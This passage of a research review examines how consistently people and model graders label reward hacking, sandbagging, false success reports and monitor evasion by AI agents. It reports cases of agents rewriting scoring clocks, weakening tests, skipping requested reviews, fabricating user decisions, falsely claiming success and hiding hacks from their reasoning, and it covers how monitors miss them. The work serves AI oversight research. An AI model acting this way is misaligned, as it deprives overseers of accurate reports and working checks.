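There is very little evidence on how well people agree about reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues used one annotator, and Gabor and colleagues describe a single human reviewer. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) had one blinded person label the reasoning in 150 confirmed hacks. Of the studies described here, only the one by Deshpande and colleagues reports agreement among several people who independently judged whether a transcript contained a reward hack. Its transcripts were artificial, and a model wrote each one either to contain a particular hack or to avoid it.

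The nearest equivalent with real agents is *Hippo* (2026), in which two people judged whether success was fortuitous in 200 runs by web-browsing agents, all of which had passed an automatic check. They agreed on 195, for a kappa of 0.95. The researchers then removed the five disagreements and one inconclusive case, and the model grader matched the people on 183 of the remaining 194 runs, for a kappa of 0.89. Removing the runs that people found hardest probably raised the grader's agreement a little. Still, the study shows that people can agree very closely on a label similar to reward hacking when the question is narrow.

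People and model graders don't always agree on what counts as reward hacking. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, recruited 247 online workers to check a model's labels on 300 transcripts. In 53 cases, two workers rated the same transcript, and they gave the same yes-or-no answers 68% of the time (kappa = 0.27). Each worker agreed with the model more often than with the other worker. This could mean the model was the most consistent of the three raters, but it doesn't show that the model was right.

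When the reference label comes from one person, that person's mistakes count against the grader. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides data for estimating the size of this effect. For 100 pairs, two annotators judged whether a strategy for exploiting a set of rules matched a change to those rules. They agreed on 83 pairs, and a third annotator decided the other 17. The model grader matched the final label on 93 of the 100 pairs.

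If the settled labels are correct and everyone makes mistakes independently, two people who agree 83% of the time are each right about 91% of the time, so the grader is at least as accurate as either of them. If the researchers had used only one annotator as the reference, the grader would have matched about 85 pairs instead of 93, and most of the apparent errors would have been the annotator's. Some of the six human labels that each BAITBENCH grader failed to match could also be annotator errors, but a second person would have to label the same runs to show how many.

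## Can raters tell sandbagging or deceit from honest error?

Raters can often recognise sandbagging or deceit when the agent has written down its plan or made a claim that nothing in the transcript supports. Otherwise they mostly have to guess. A reward hack leaves something to inspect, such as an edited test, but sandbagging may leave only a poor result and deceit only a false statement, and both can have innocent explanations.

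### The same act under several labels

An agent in METR's data abandoned a machine-learning task with half its tokens unused. It may have lacked the skill, misjudged the task, lost track of its token budget or deliberately held back, and its last message could be the same in every case.

A false report of success is just as ambiguous. The agent may have misread a log, assumed a repair had worked without checking it, or known that it had failed. Such reports are common. In *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair live software systems, agents carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 runs on tasks with several faults. They declared the job complete in 549 of those runs. The count doesn't show how often the agent knew the repair was incomplete.

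### Where MALT's sandbagging came from

METR published MALT in October 2025 to find out whether it could trust its model graders. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. They judged 1,014 benign and found some behaviour of interest in 1,676. The remaining 8,229 are presumed benign, with an expected label error of about 6%.

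Only 171 of the 1,676 runs arose without prompting. Among these, MALT lists 103 natural cases of reward hacking, which come from 98 separate runs because five transcripts have two reward-hacking labels each. The natural runs also include 32 in which the agent gave up with ample resources left and 15 in which it reasoned about matters such as whether it was being tested. METR also looked for sandbagging and found no natural cases beyond ambiguous ones like these. In 15 of the 32 runs where the agent gave up, it left no visible reasoning, so a rater would have only its actions to go on. The label for these runs is "gives up", which is sensible because it describes what the agent did without explaining why.

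To get clear cases, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave. This produced 1,505 runs, including 445 of sabotage, 419 of refusal and 150 in which the model imitated a weaker one. In one run, the agent planned to make some reasoning errors, show increasing frustration and then submit a wrong formula. People reviewed the runs, but the labels are credible mainly because the model had been instructed to underperform. They don't show that a rater unaware of the instruction would have chosen the same label, and METR reports no agreement figure for its reviewers.

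METR also had to hide the instruction from the graders. The model often wrote in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task, so METR had another model edit the reasoning, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. The researchers read a hundred edited runs and found no incorrect edits. But the editing made obedience look like a wish, and it left many agents openly stating their intent to sabotage, which a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might not do.

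By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had also found that models could underperform when prompted, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That may be out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI found examples of sandbagging when it tested GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. These examples are evidence of spontaneous sandbagging only if nobody had asked the model to underperform.

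### How much the written reasoning helped

The graders in MALT scored each transcript from 0 to 10. The best graders ranked a reward hack above a benign run 96% of the time and a sandbagging run above a benign one 91% of the time (guessing would give 50%). At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, the best graders caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging.

METR then hid the agents' reasoning from the graders. This made little difference for reward hacking, but the graders got worse at detecting sandbagging. METR's explanation is that an attempted hack has to appear somewhere in the agent's output, usually its code, while a decision to hold back may appear only in its reasoning. How much worse the graders got is less clear, because METR calls the drop meaningful in one place and slight in another. The reward-hacking comparison is also noisy, because only 45 of the natural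 hacks came with visible reasoning.

Part of the loss came from how the labels were defined. The sandbagging graders were told to flag agents that reasoned about whether to underperform, as well as those that did underperform. MALT has 268 instructed runs labelled for that kind of reasoning. In one, the agent considered whether it was in an evaluation or in training, concluded it was in training, and planned to do the task correctly. When the reasoning is hidden, a run like this contains no evidence for graders to flag. So the experiment shows that seeing an agent's reasoning helps graders find certain thoughts, which is slightly different from showing that it helps them explain a poor result.

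The style of the reasoning mattered much less than its presence. Graders performed about as well when the reasoning was rewritten to be shorter, vaguer, padded with irrelevant musings or split between languages. But the rewrites were meant to keep any mention of sabotage, so the results don't show what happens when an agent leaves its plan out.

These scores also come from an easier task than safety teams would often face. The graders had to distinguish either sandbagging or reward hacking from benign work, but not from each other. When METR added runs with the other kind of misbehaviour, graders looking for reward hacking tended to flag sandbagging, and vice versa, so in this test they were better at detecting misbehaviour than at identifying its type. Loose instructions may have caused the confusion, and better ones might fix it.

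### Mistaken or made up?

False reports of success are easier to study than sandbagging because agents make them in ordinary work. In August 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published a study of 8,600 real coding sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from its own use of coding agents. A model grader, Claude Opus 5, looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means describing the work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a test, review or other check without the user's permission.

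An agent can oversell without meaning to. The grader had to decide whether the agent's messages would mislead someone who read nothing else, when the agent had accurate information in its own tool outputs or reasoning. The agent's beliefs and motives mattered more when the grader next decided whether the case was severe. Either serious consequences or flagrant conduct was enough for a severe label, but an agent that had honestly misunderstood was excused.

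Transluce told the grader to separate fabrication from incompetence by checking whether the transcript contains a source the agent could have misread. An agent that misreads a test summary, for example, has made an error. If the transcript contains no source for a reported result, the grader treats the result as fabricated, even when nothing shows what the agent believed.

In Transluce's clearest example, an agent had to interview the user about a project and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen questions. After each one, the agent's reasoning included a choice the user had supposedly made, and the agent saved a dozen of these decisions in a file. When the confused user asked where the answers had come from, the agent replied, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself". Transluce classed the case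 as severe.

The severe label seems right, since the file recorded decisions the user had never made. But it isn't clear that the agent was lying. Its private reasoning also stated that the user had chosen each option, so a rater looking for a plan to deceive would not have found one. Language models can produce unfounded statements without any sign of recognizing them as such, so although "fabrication" describes the agent's conduct well here, it is weak evidence that the agent intended to deceive.

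Another agent added a link to a website's menu, deployed the change, and listed the link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. It had some basis for the claim, because it had written the link and the deployment had succeeded. Transluce classifies this as overselling, but not as severe overselling, and marks it a "tough call". The grader uses that flag when the arguments on each side are about equally strong, so that repeated grading would split roughly evenly, or when its verdict changes as it works through the case.

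Such a flag lets readers see how much of a reported rate is open to dispute. However, the grader could apply it only to whether the behaviour had occurred, not to how severe it was. Rating severity required the grader to separate honest misunderstanding from fabrication, so the grader could not flag doubt about the hardest judgement in the scheme.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed every case the grader had called severe. It wrote the best argument it could that the behaviour was absent and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read the disagreements and revised their instructions. The second review protects agents against false accusations but does not catch cases the grader missed, because no model argued for guilt in the sessions the grader had cleared. The grader also had to treat anything unknown as not severe.

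Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. It compared the grader's labels with a small hand-labelled set but reports no agreement figure, so the study doesn't show how often a person would reach the same verdicts. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had written explicit rules about code review, and an agent can only evade a review that someone has asked for.

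Under the instructions for monitor evasion, raters excuse an agent that was wrong about a fact, such as what a command does, but not one that knew about a check and judged it safe to skip. This is nearly the same distinction that Reason draws between mistakes and violations. Agents sometimes wrote such judgements down. One noted that the user had explicitly requested a full review process, decided that a small fix didn't need it, and concluded, "Let me just build it directly". Few accident files are that explicit, but trained HFACS raters seldom confused violations with errors when the description supplied the intent.

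Transluce chose not to measure laziness. Its researchers saw agents that could easily have checked their claims more thoroughly, or that seemed to avoid a task, but they found it hard to prove that an agent had neglected something. Raters face the same problem with MALT's 32 cases of giving up.

### A repair that lasted less than a second

*Incident-Arena* includes an experiment that gives unusually good evidence of why agents made false reports. The researchers altered a database repair task so that no repair could last, because an outside process that the agent could not reach brought the fault back about once a second. They ran one agent configuration 17 times on this version and 17 times on the normal one. Each time, the agent had to state whether the fault was resolved.

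On the altered task, 11 of the 17 agents reported a successful repair and 6 reported that the fault remained. The tool logs showed that before every false report, the agent had successfully written to the database, because its test happened to fall in the brief gap before the fault returned. The researchers concluded that these agents were overconfident after a check that had briefly worked. Transluce's rule would probably excuse them too, since a successful write is a real signal that an agent can misinterpret. A rater who saw only the report and the broken database could reasonably have called all 11 deceptive.

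On the normal task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and said so. This is limited evidence of honesty, because an agent that always claimed success would have had the same record. The six agents that admitted failure on the altered task are better evidence that this configuration did not claim success every time.

The experiment tested the benchmark's scoring, which correctly failed all 11 false reports. It involved one configuration, and the paper mentions no second reader of the logs. But it shows that a rater can't clear an agent of lying without a record of what the agent saw just before it made the claim.

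### When the reasoning omits the hack

Raters can also ask whether an agent's reasoning is deceptive. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers trained small coding models with a test system they could cheat, for example by shutting it down before it checked any answers. Model graders then judged whether the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks acknowledged the hack, disguised it as something legitimate, or hid it by reading like an ordinary attempt at the problem. The researchers counted both disguising and hiding as deceptive.

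Three graders labelled the same 491 hacks by one model. A person who could not see their labels also labelled 150 of the hacks, chosen at random.

| Rater | Labelled deceptive | Agreement with the person on 150 hacks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.1% of 491 | 93.3% | 0.829 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.8% of 491 | 89.3% | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% of 491 | 87.3% | 0.699 |
| Person | 24.0% of 150 | – | – |

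Most of the gap between GPT-5.5's 35.4% and the person's 24.0% probably reflects a real difference in how they label, though some of it could be chance because the figures come from different samples. The agreement and kappa figures imply that GPT-5.5 labelled about 35% of the shared 150 hacks as deceptive. It disagreed with the person on 19 of them, and GPT-5.5 must have been the one that labelled nearly all of those deceptive. Even with a respectable kappa of 0.699, choosing GPT-5.5 over the person would raise the reported rate of deception by almost half.

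The three model graders all agreed on 92.3% of the 491 hacks, and each reported more deception than the human rater did. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether that person was lenient or the models all applied a stricter standard.

"Deceptive" is also a strong word for what the raters were judging. Claude labeled 29.3% of this model's hacks as hidden and only 0.8% as disguised. A hidden hack is one that the agent leaves out of its reasoning, and the agents were told to keep their reasoning brief, so some hacks may have been left out only for brevity.

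Besides brevity, the way a prompt describes the hacks also seems to affect whether a model acknowledges them. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model with prompts that described the hacks in different ways. The model acknowledged 97.7% of its hacks when trained with a neutral description. When it was trained with a prompt that told it not to hack, it still hacked but acknowledged none of the hacks, hiding 78.4% and disguising 21.6%. Both prompts asked for brief reasoning.

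The researchers also checked whether a version of the smaller model, trained with a prompt that called hacking misaligned, had become confused about what counts as cheating. In multiple-choice questions, it still identified the tricks as reward hacks. But when asked about using them itself, it tended to answer that they prevented reward hacking. A rater who saw only its reasoning might take this for a sincere mistake, but the model's other answers show that it had the relevant knowledge. The paper calls this rationalisation, which seems more accurate than either "lie" or "honest error".

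### Label the intent or the conduct?

Some evaluators prefer not to infer intent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, and the label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent. A rater using this definition compares the agent's actions with the limits of the task. During one hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI needed to respond whether or not the model thought this was allowed.

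In the same research, every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, but the models often did not mention it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. A rater who required written evidence of intent would exclude many of these cases. In other cases, the agent considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it, which is about the strongest evidence of intent a rater can get.

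Such evidence may become harder to find. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling the reasoning they do show. When OpenAI tested whether its models would alter their reasoning on request, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express. Reasoning that admits to a plan is still strong evidence of sandbagging or deceit, but innocent-looking reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of honest error.

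Intent labels would still be useful. The agents that misjudged the flickering database need to check more carefully, and telling them to test the repair for a full minute would probably help. That instruction would do little for an agent that knows its repair has failed and wants to conceal it. If both cases are labeled "false report", a developer can count the misled users correctly but can't tell which problem to fix.

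Labelling by consequences can also give identical behaviour different labels. In Transluce's scheme, a false claim that tests passed can be severe if the untested code went live and not severe if it stayed in a draft. This is a sensible way to rank incidents by harm, but a flawed measure of an agent's honesty. The anaesthetists' ratings of care had the same flaw, because they changed with the patient's outcome.

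Conduct labels can also be wrong. In one MALT run, the agent rewrote the clock used for scoring so that its program would seem a thousand times faster, and explained this in a comment. The grader, o4-mini, gave the run a cheating score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A second rater can settle that disagreement by opening the file, but there may be no similar evidence to check when raters disagree about what the agent believed.

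Published rates are therefore better based on conduct than on intent. Evaluators can record intent as a separate label, allow "cannot tell" as an answer, and use the label where the reasoning or the tool logs support it. This works well for false reports and rule-breaking, which are worth counting whatever the intent.

Sandbagging is hard to identify from a single transcript, because the conduct is only a poor result or an early stop, and most of those are innocent. METR suggests comparing a model's performance across tasks and evaluations instead of examining transcripts one at a time. If a model repeatedly solved a problem in ordinary use but failed it whenever the prompt mentioned a test, that contrast would be much better evidence of sandbagging than any single failed run.

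## How much does the result depend on which model does the grading?

The reported rate of reward hacking can more than quadruple when only the grading model changes. In *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair live software systems, four models graded the trials with the same pipeline and settings. Of the 2,272 trials that all four scored, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% for reward hacking and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%.

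Each grader gave every trial a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Trials scoring 0.3 or more counted as suspicious. This broad class includes probing for solution files, which mostly had no effect on the outcome. Trials scoring 0.85 or more counted as exploits, meaning that the agent had a strategy for passing the checks instead of making the intended repair.

| Grader | Flagged (suspicious or exploit) | Exploit only | Trials refused, of 3,000 |
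|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% | 138 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% | 696 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% | 11 |

The benchmark's main results on reward hacking use labels from Astra, the harshest of the four graders. Its conclusion that all the agents made significant attempts at reward hacking would look much weaker with Opus 5's labels. The comparison can't show which grader is right, as the paper acknowledges.

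Astra and both Claude models were also among the agents graded, but leniency towards their own work can explain only part of the 53-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5 produced 300 of the 3,000 trials, so leniency towards its own work could account for at most 13 points. Any leniency by Astra towards its own work would have narrowed the gap.

### Same order, different cut-off

The table below compares the graders in pairs. Rank correlation measures how similarly two graders rank the trials by how suspicious they are, whatever scores they use. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

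| Pair of graders | Same category | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 0.632 | 0.671 |
| Opus 5 and Gemini | 82.5% | 0.501 | 0.537 |
| Opus 5 and Astra | 44.4% | 0.121 | 0.625 |
| Opus 5.5 and Gemini | 87.7% | 0.670 | 0.720 |
| Opus 5.5 and Astra | 51.0% | 0.204 | 0.854 |
| Gemini and Astra | 58.8% | 0.307 | 0.642 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra have the highest rank correlation of any pair but the second-lowest kappa. For example, suppose Opus 5.5 scores five trials 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.4, and Astra scores the same trials 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Both graders put the trials in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the cut-off of 0.3 falls at a different point in that order for each grader, so Opus 5.5 flags one trial, Astra flags four, and kappa is only about 0.12.

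The published percentages suggest that Astra flagged nearly every trial that Opus 5.5 flagged, plus about 1,100 others. With that many extra flags, the two graders could have agreed on the category of at most 51.9% of trials, even if Astra had flagged everything Opus 5.5 did. They agreed on 51.0%, so Astra must have flagged all but about a dozen, at most, of the roughly 459 trials that Opus 5.5 flagged.

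The cut-off doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Astra called roughly 73 trials exploits, and the same arithmetic implies that Opus 5.5 classed at least two-thirds of them as honest. A few dozen trials out of 2,272 barely affect a rank correlation, but these are the ones a safety team would most want to classify correctly.

Evaluators can reduce the cut-off problem by setting a separate threshold for each grader. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this because its graders use different parts of a 0–10 scale. It sets each grader's threshold at the score where that grader flags 5% of honest runs. This method requires a set of runs already known to be honest, and it helps only when graders rank the runs similarly. It would therefore do less for Opus 5 and Gemini, whose rank correlation is 0.537.

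### Trials that some graders refused

The comparison leaves out 728 of the 3,000 trials, nearly all of them because Opus 5.5 refused to grade them. Using only the shared trials is the fairest way to compare the graders, but the resulting rates cover only 76% of the benchmark. The missing trials may also differ from the rest. If safeguards against cyberattacks caused the refusals, Opus 5.5 would have been most likely to refuse transcripts in which an agent attacked something, and some of those attacks could be reward hacks.

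Opus 5.5's rate for all 3,000 trials could be from 15% to 40%, depending on how it would have labelled the missing ones. Astra's rate could not be below about 52%. The refusals therefore can't account for the gap between the two graders, but they make Opus 5.5's rate very uncertain.

### Harder questions

Graders also agree less when they have to judge why an agent did something. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), 150 agents tried to reach destinations in a simulated New York while 100 others tried to talk them into detours past advertising billboards. Three models from different companies rated 200 of the journeys from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.648 for how directly the agent pursued its goal but 0.204 for its susceptibility to manipulation. Kappa between pairs of graders, counting near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.619 to 0.757 for goal-directedness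 and from 0.127 to 0.302 for susceptibility.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of telling a harmless detour from a subtle manipulation. The graders may also have lacked the best evidence, because the paper lists the agent's locations and reasoning among the things they saw, but not the messages that were supposed to have manipulated it. The scale is also confusing, because the paper defines "manipulation susceptibility" as the extent to which an agent resists distraction. If the graders' instructions contained the same contradiction, a 5 could have meant either complete resistance or none.

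*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found a similar problem with judging whether a model's written reasoning is candid. Models answered questions that contained a planted hint, and three automatic classifiers judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. On the same data, the classifiers produced acknowledgment rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Much of the disagreement went one way. For hints that tested sycophancy, one classifier counted 883 cases as acknowledged that a Claude Sonnet grader did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The choice of grader also changed how the models ranked. One model came first under that classifier and seventh under Claude Sonnet.

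### Does a grader agree with itself?

Like a person, a model can label the same case differently on different occasions, even with identical instructions, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on the same material. The models judged whether summaries were consistent with the original articles and which of two chatbots had done better in a conversation.

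| Alpha across three identical runs | Summaries | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. The safety professionals who repeated Ergai's HFACS test after two weeks had an alpha of 0.77 with their own earlier answers. The tasks are too different to strictly rank people against models, and the people may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

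Turning off random sampling makes a model more repeatable. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that it also lowered accuracy, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is about the size of the ordinary variation between runs. It doesn't make commercial models fully repeatable, either. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 50 comparisons at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness, and the model's answer changed at least once on 20% of them.

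Newer models answering a narrow question can be much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and checked the tool records to see which files they had opened. When an agent had skipped some, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether its report admitted the gap, omitted it or falsely claimed a complete review. The grader labelled 774 such reports eight times each, and all eight labels matched for 91.1% of them. Where the labels varied, it was mostly between an omission and a false claim. The study counts both as misleading, so the overall rate of misleading reports hardly changed.

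The researchers gave Opus 4.8 the list of unopened files, so it did not have to work out what the agent had done or intended. That probably explains much of its consistency. A grader looking for sandbagging has to work out both without such a list.

### Model, instructions or chance?

Two graders may give different results because of the models, their instructions or random variation between runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured all three on the same material. GPT-4.1 compared two models' fixed answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, judging each comparison a win, a loss or a tie. Yorke repeated the grading unchanged, then with different instructions. Yorke had replaced GPT-4.1 with other models in an earlier test.

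| What changed | Outcomes that changed | Excess over unchanged reruns (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.2% | – |
| Added a description of the task | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy ahead of helpfulness | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Asked for a verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | 35.0% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader | 38.3% | 19.0 |

The last column corrects for variation that happens anyway, which a simple count of changed verdicts would attribute to the instructions. This variation accounted for most of the apparent effect of the first two changes of instructions. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a larger effect than switching models, but that version also dropped other instructions, including one to look for errors. *JudgeSense* (2026), which makes the same kind of correction for 25 graders, found that rewording instructions reduced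 agreement on all four of its tasks.

Switching the grader to Gemini changed 38.3% of Yorke's outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.18 points out of 100, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. In *Incident-Arena*, Opus 5.5 and Astra disagreed almost entirely in one direction, so their rates were far apart. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that individual labels are reliable. Nor does a similar ranking give much reason to expect that the totals will match.

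Changing the prompt's wording can also push rates in one direction. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same chatbot replies with each. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Three prompts that differed only in surface wording produced rates up to 20 points apart. For GPT-4.1's replies, the range across all 12 prompts was only 2.1 points. Zhang had no human labels, so he couldn't determine which prompt was most accurate.

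*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested grading instructions on 400 records of agents' work at a simulated customer-support desk. Of these, 300 contained one planted fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of the 100 clean records. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of the clean records and caught 86% of the faults.

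Part of that improvement came from seeing more of the record. To separate this effect from that of the instructions, Mohammadi also showed the model every step but asked only about the reply. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the model then flagged faulty records 69 percentage points more often than the matching clean ones. With instructions to check each step, the difference was 100 points. But a smaller model given the same instructions flagged every clean record, so a prompt that works well with one grader can be useless with another.

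In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models grade whether agents had planned the right tool calls. Asking for a separate score on each aspect, instead of a free-form judgement, brought one grader up to 6.5 points closer to the reference scores. With another grader and agent, the benefit was smaller and disappeared on hard tasks. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

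Both studies graded competence, not cheating or deceit. *Incident-Arena* graded cheating, but each model scored each trial only once, so some of the disagreement could be random variation between runs. However, random variation would not normally make Astra the harsher grader in almost every disagreement with Opus 5.5.

### Why graders make the same mistakes

High agreement between graders is good evidence that they are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers with the better answer already labelled. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56.

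Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent graders:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of graders and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Three graders with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an equivalent of 2.18 for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

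An obvious explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models may pick up the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a grader tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, which inflates the scores of models less accurate than the grader. If graders and agents share mistaken beliefs about what a task allows, graders could overlook hacks in the same way.

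Using graders from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Similarly, in *Incident-Arena*, Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher kappa with Gemini than with Opus 5.

Graders can also make the same errors because of their instructions. When Verma and colleagues withheld the correct answer, average agreement between graders rose from 79.1% to 92.6%, and kappa rose from 0.419 to 0.559. They attribute the increase to the prompt, which told graders to give full marks by default, rather than to real consensus.

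Some shared "mistakes" may be errors in the reference labels. If 4% of those labels were wrong, and three graders each made independent mistakes on 4% of cases, each grader would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because all three would usually be marked wrong whenever the reference label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56, which is not far from that figure, and they say their experiment does not identify the cause.

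*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists further possible explanations, including an overly literal reading of the instructions and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. Its data can't separate these from shared training either. The distinction matters for runs like the five where both of Prasad and colleagues' graders disagreed with the human label. If the graders share a blind spot there, a similar third grader would probably repeat the error.

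## What do unreliable labels do to a reported rate, and can it be corrected?

When a behaviour is rare, a grader that labels 95% of transcripts correctly can still report more than three times the true rate. It catches some of the runs that contain the behaviour, but it also wrongly flags some of the runs that don't. If $\pi$ is the base rate, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, the reported rate is

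$$p = \text{Se} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{Sp})(1 - \pi)$$

The first term is the share of runs in which the grader catches a hack. The second is the grader's false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, multiplied by the share of runs without a hack.

A grader with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5% would perform about as well as the best monitors METR tested on MALT. METR set the false-positive rate at 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a hack, this grader would flag 17 of them and 49 of the 980 transcripts without one. The reported rate would be 6.6% instead of the true 2%, and about three in four flags would be false.

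| True rate | Hacks caught per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Reported rate | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 8.5 | 49.5 | 5.8% | 85% |
| 2% | 17 | 49 | 6.6% | 74% |
| 4% | 34 | 48 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 25% | 212.5 | 37.5 | 25.0% | 15% |
| 50% | 425 | 25 | 45.0% | 6% |

The reported rate is correct only when the true rate is 25%, because there are then as many false flags as missed hacks. The grader overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates, which here is 5 / (5 + 15).

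Labelling errors can have little effect on the reported rate of a common behaviour. *Wink* (2026) used model graders to look for misbehaviour in the production traffic of coding agents and found it in about 29% of runs. If a single grader with the error rates above had produced that figure, the true rate would be 30%. But *Wink* used a separate classifier for each kind of misbehaviour, and false flags add up across classifiers. If four classifiers each wrongly flagged 5% of runs without misbehaviour, independently of one another, together they would flag about 19% of those runs.

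### Precision depends on the base rate

Precision is the share of a grader's flags that are correct. For the grader in the table, it is 26% when the true rate is 2% and 94% when the true rate is 50%, even though the grader's error rates are the same in both cases. Precision measured on a test set that is half hacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical actions before an agent takes them, allows for this by recalculating precision at a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of the unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. The grader in the table would fail, with a precision of 60%. The 8% figure estimates the share of user queries that are malicious, so it may be much too high for agents misbehaving of their own accord. A monitor that only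 just passed both tests would wrongly flag 2.8% of innocent cases, and at a base rate of 2% its precision would fall to 35%.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce's study of real coding sessions, reports a 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion. Even a small false-positive rate could substantially inflate this figure. If the grader wrongly labeled 1% of innocent sessions severe and caught 85% of the real cases, about half of the 1.9% would be false positives and the true rate would be about 1.1%.

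Transluce tried hard to avoid false positives, and the real false-positive rate may be well below 1%, but its checks were too small to establish this. The researchers ran their instructions on 100 random sessions and spot-checked the ones the grader called severe. Even if they had read all 100 and found no false positives, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Trying to avoid false positives probably also made the grader miss more real cases. If it produced no false positives but caught only half of the severe cases, the true rate of severe cases would be 3.8%, twice the reported 1.9%. So it isn't clear whether the reported rate is too high or too low.

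### What happens to comparisons between models

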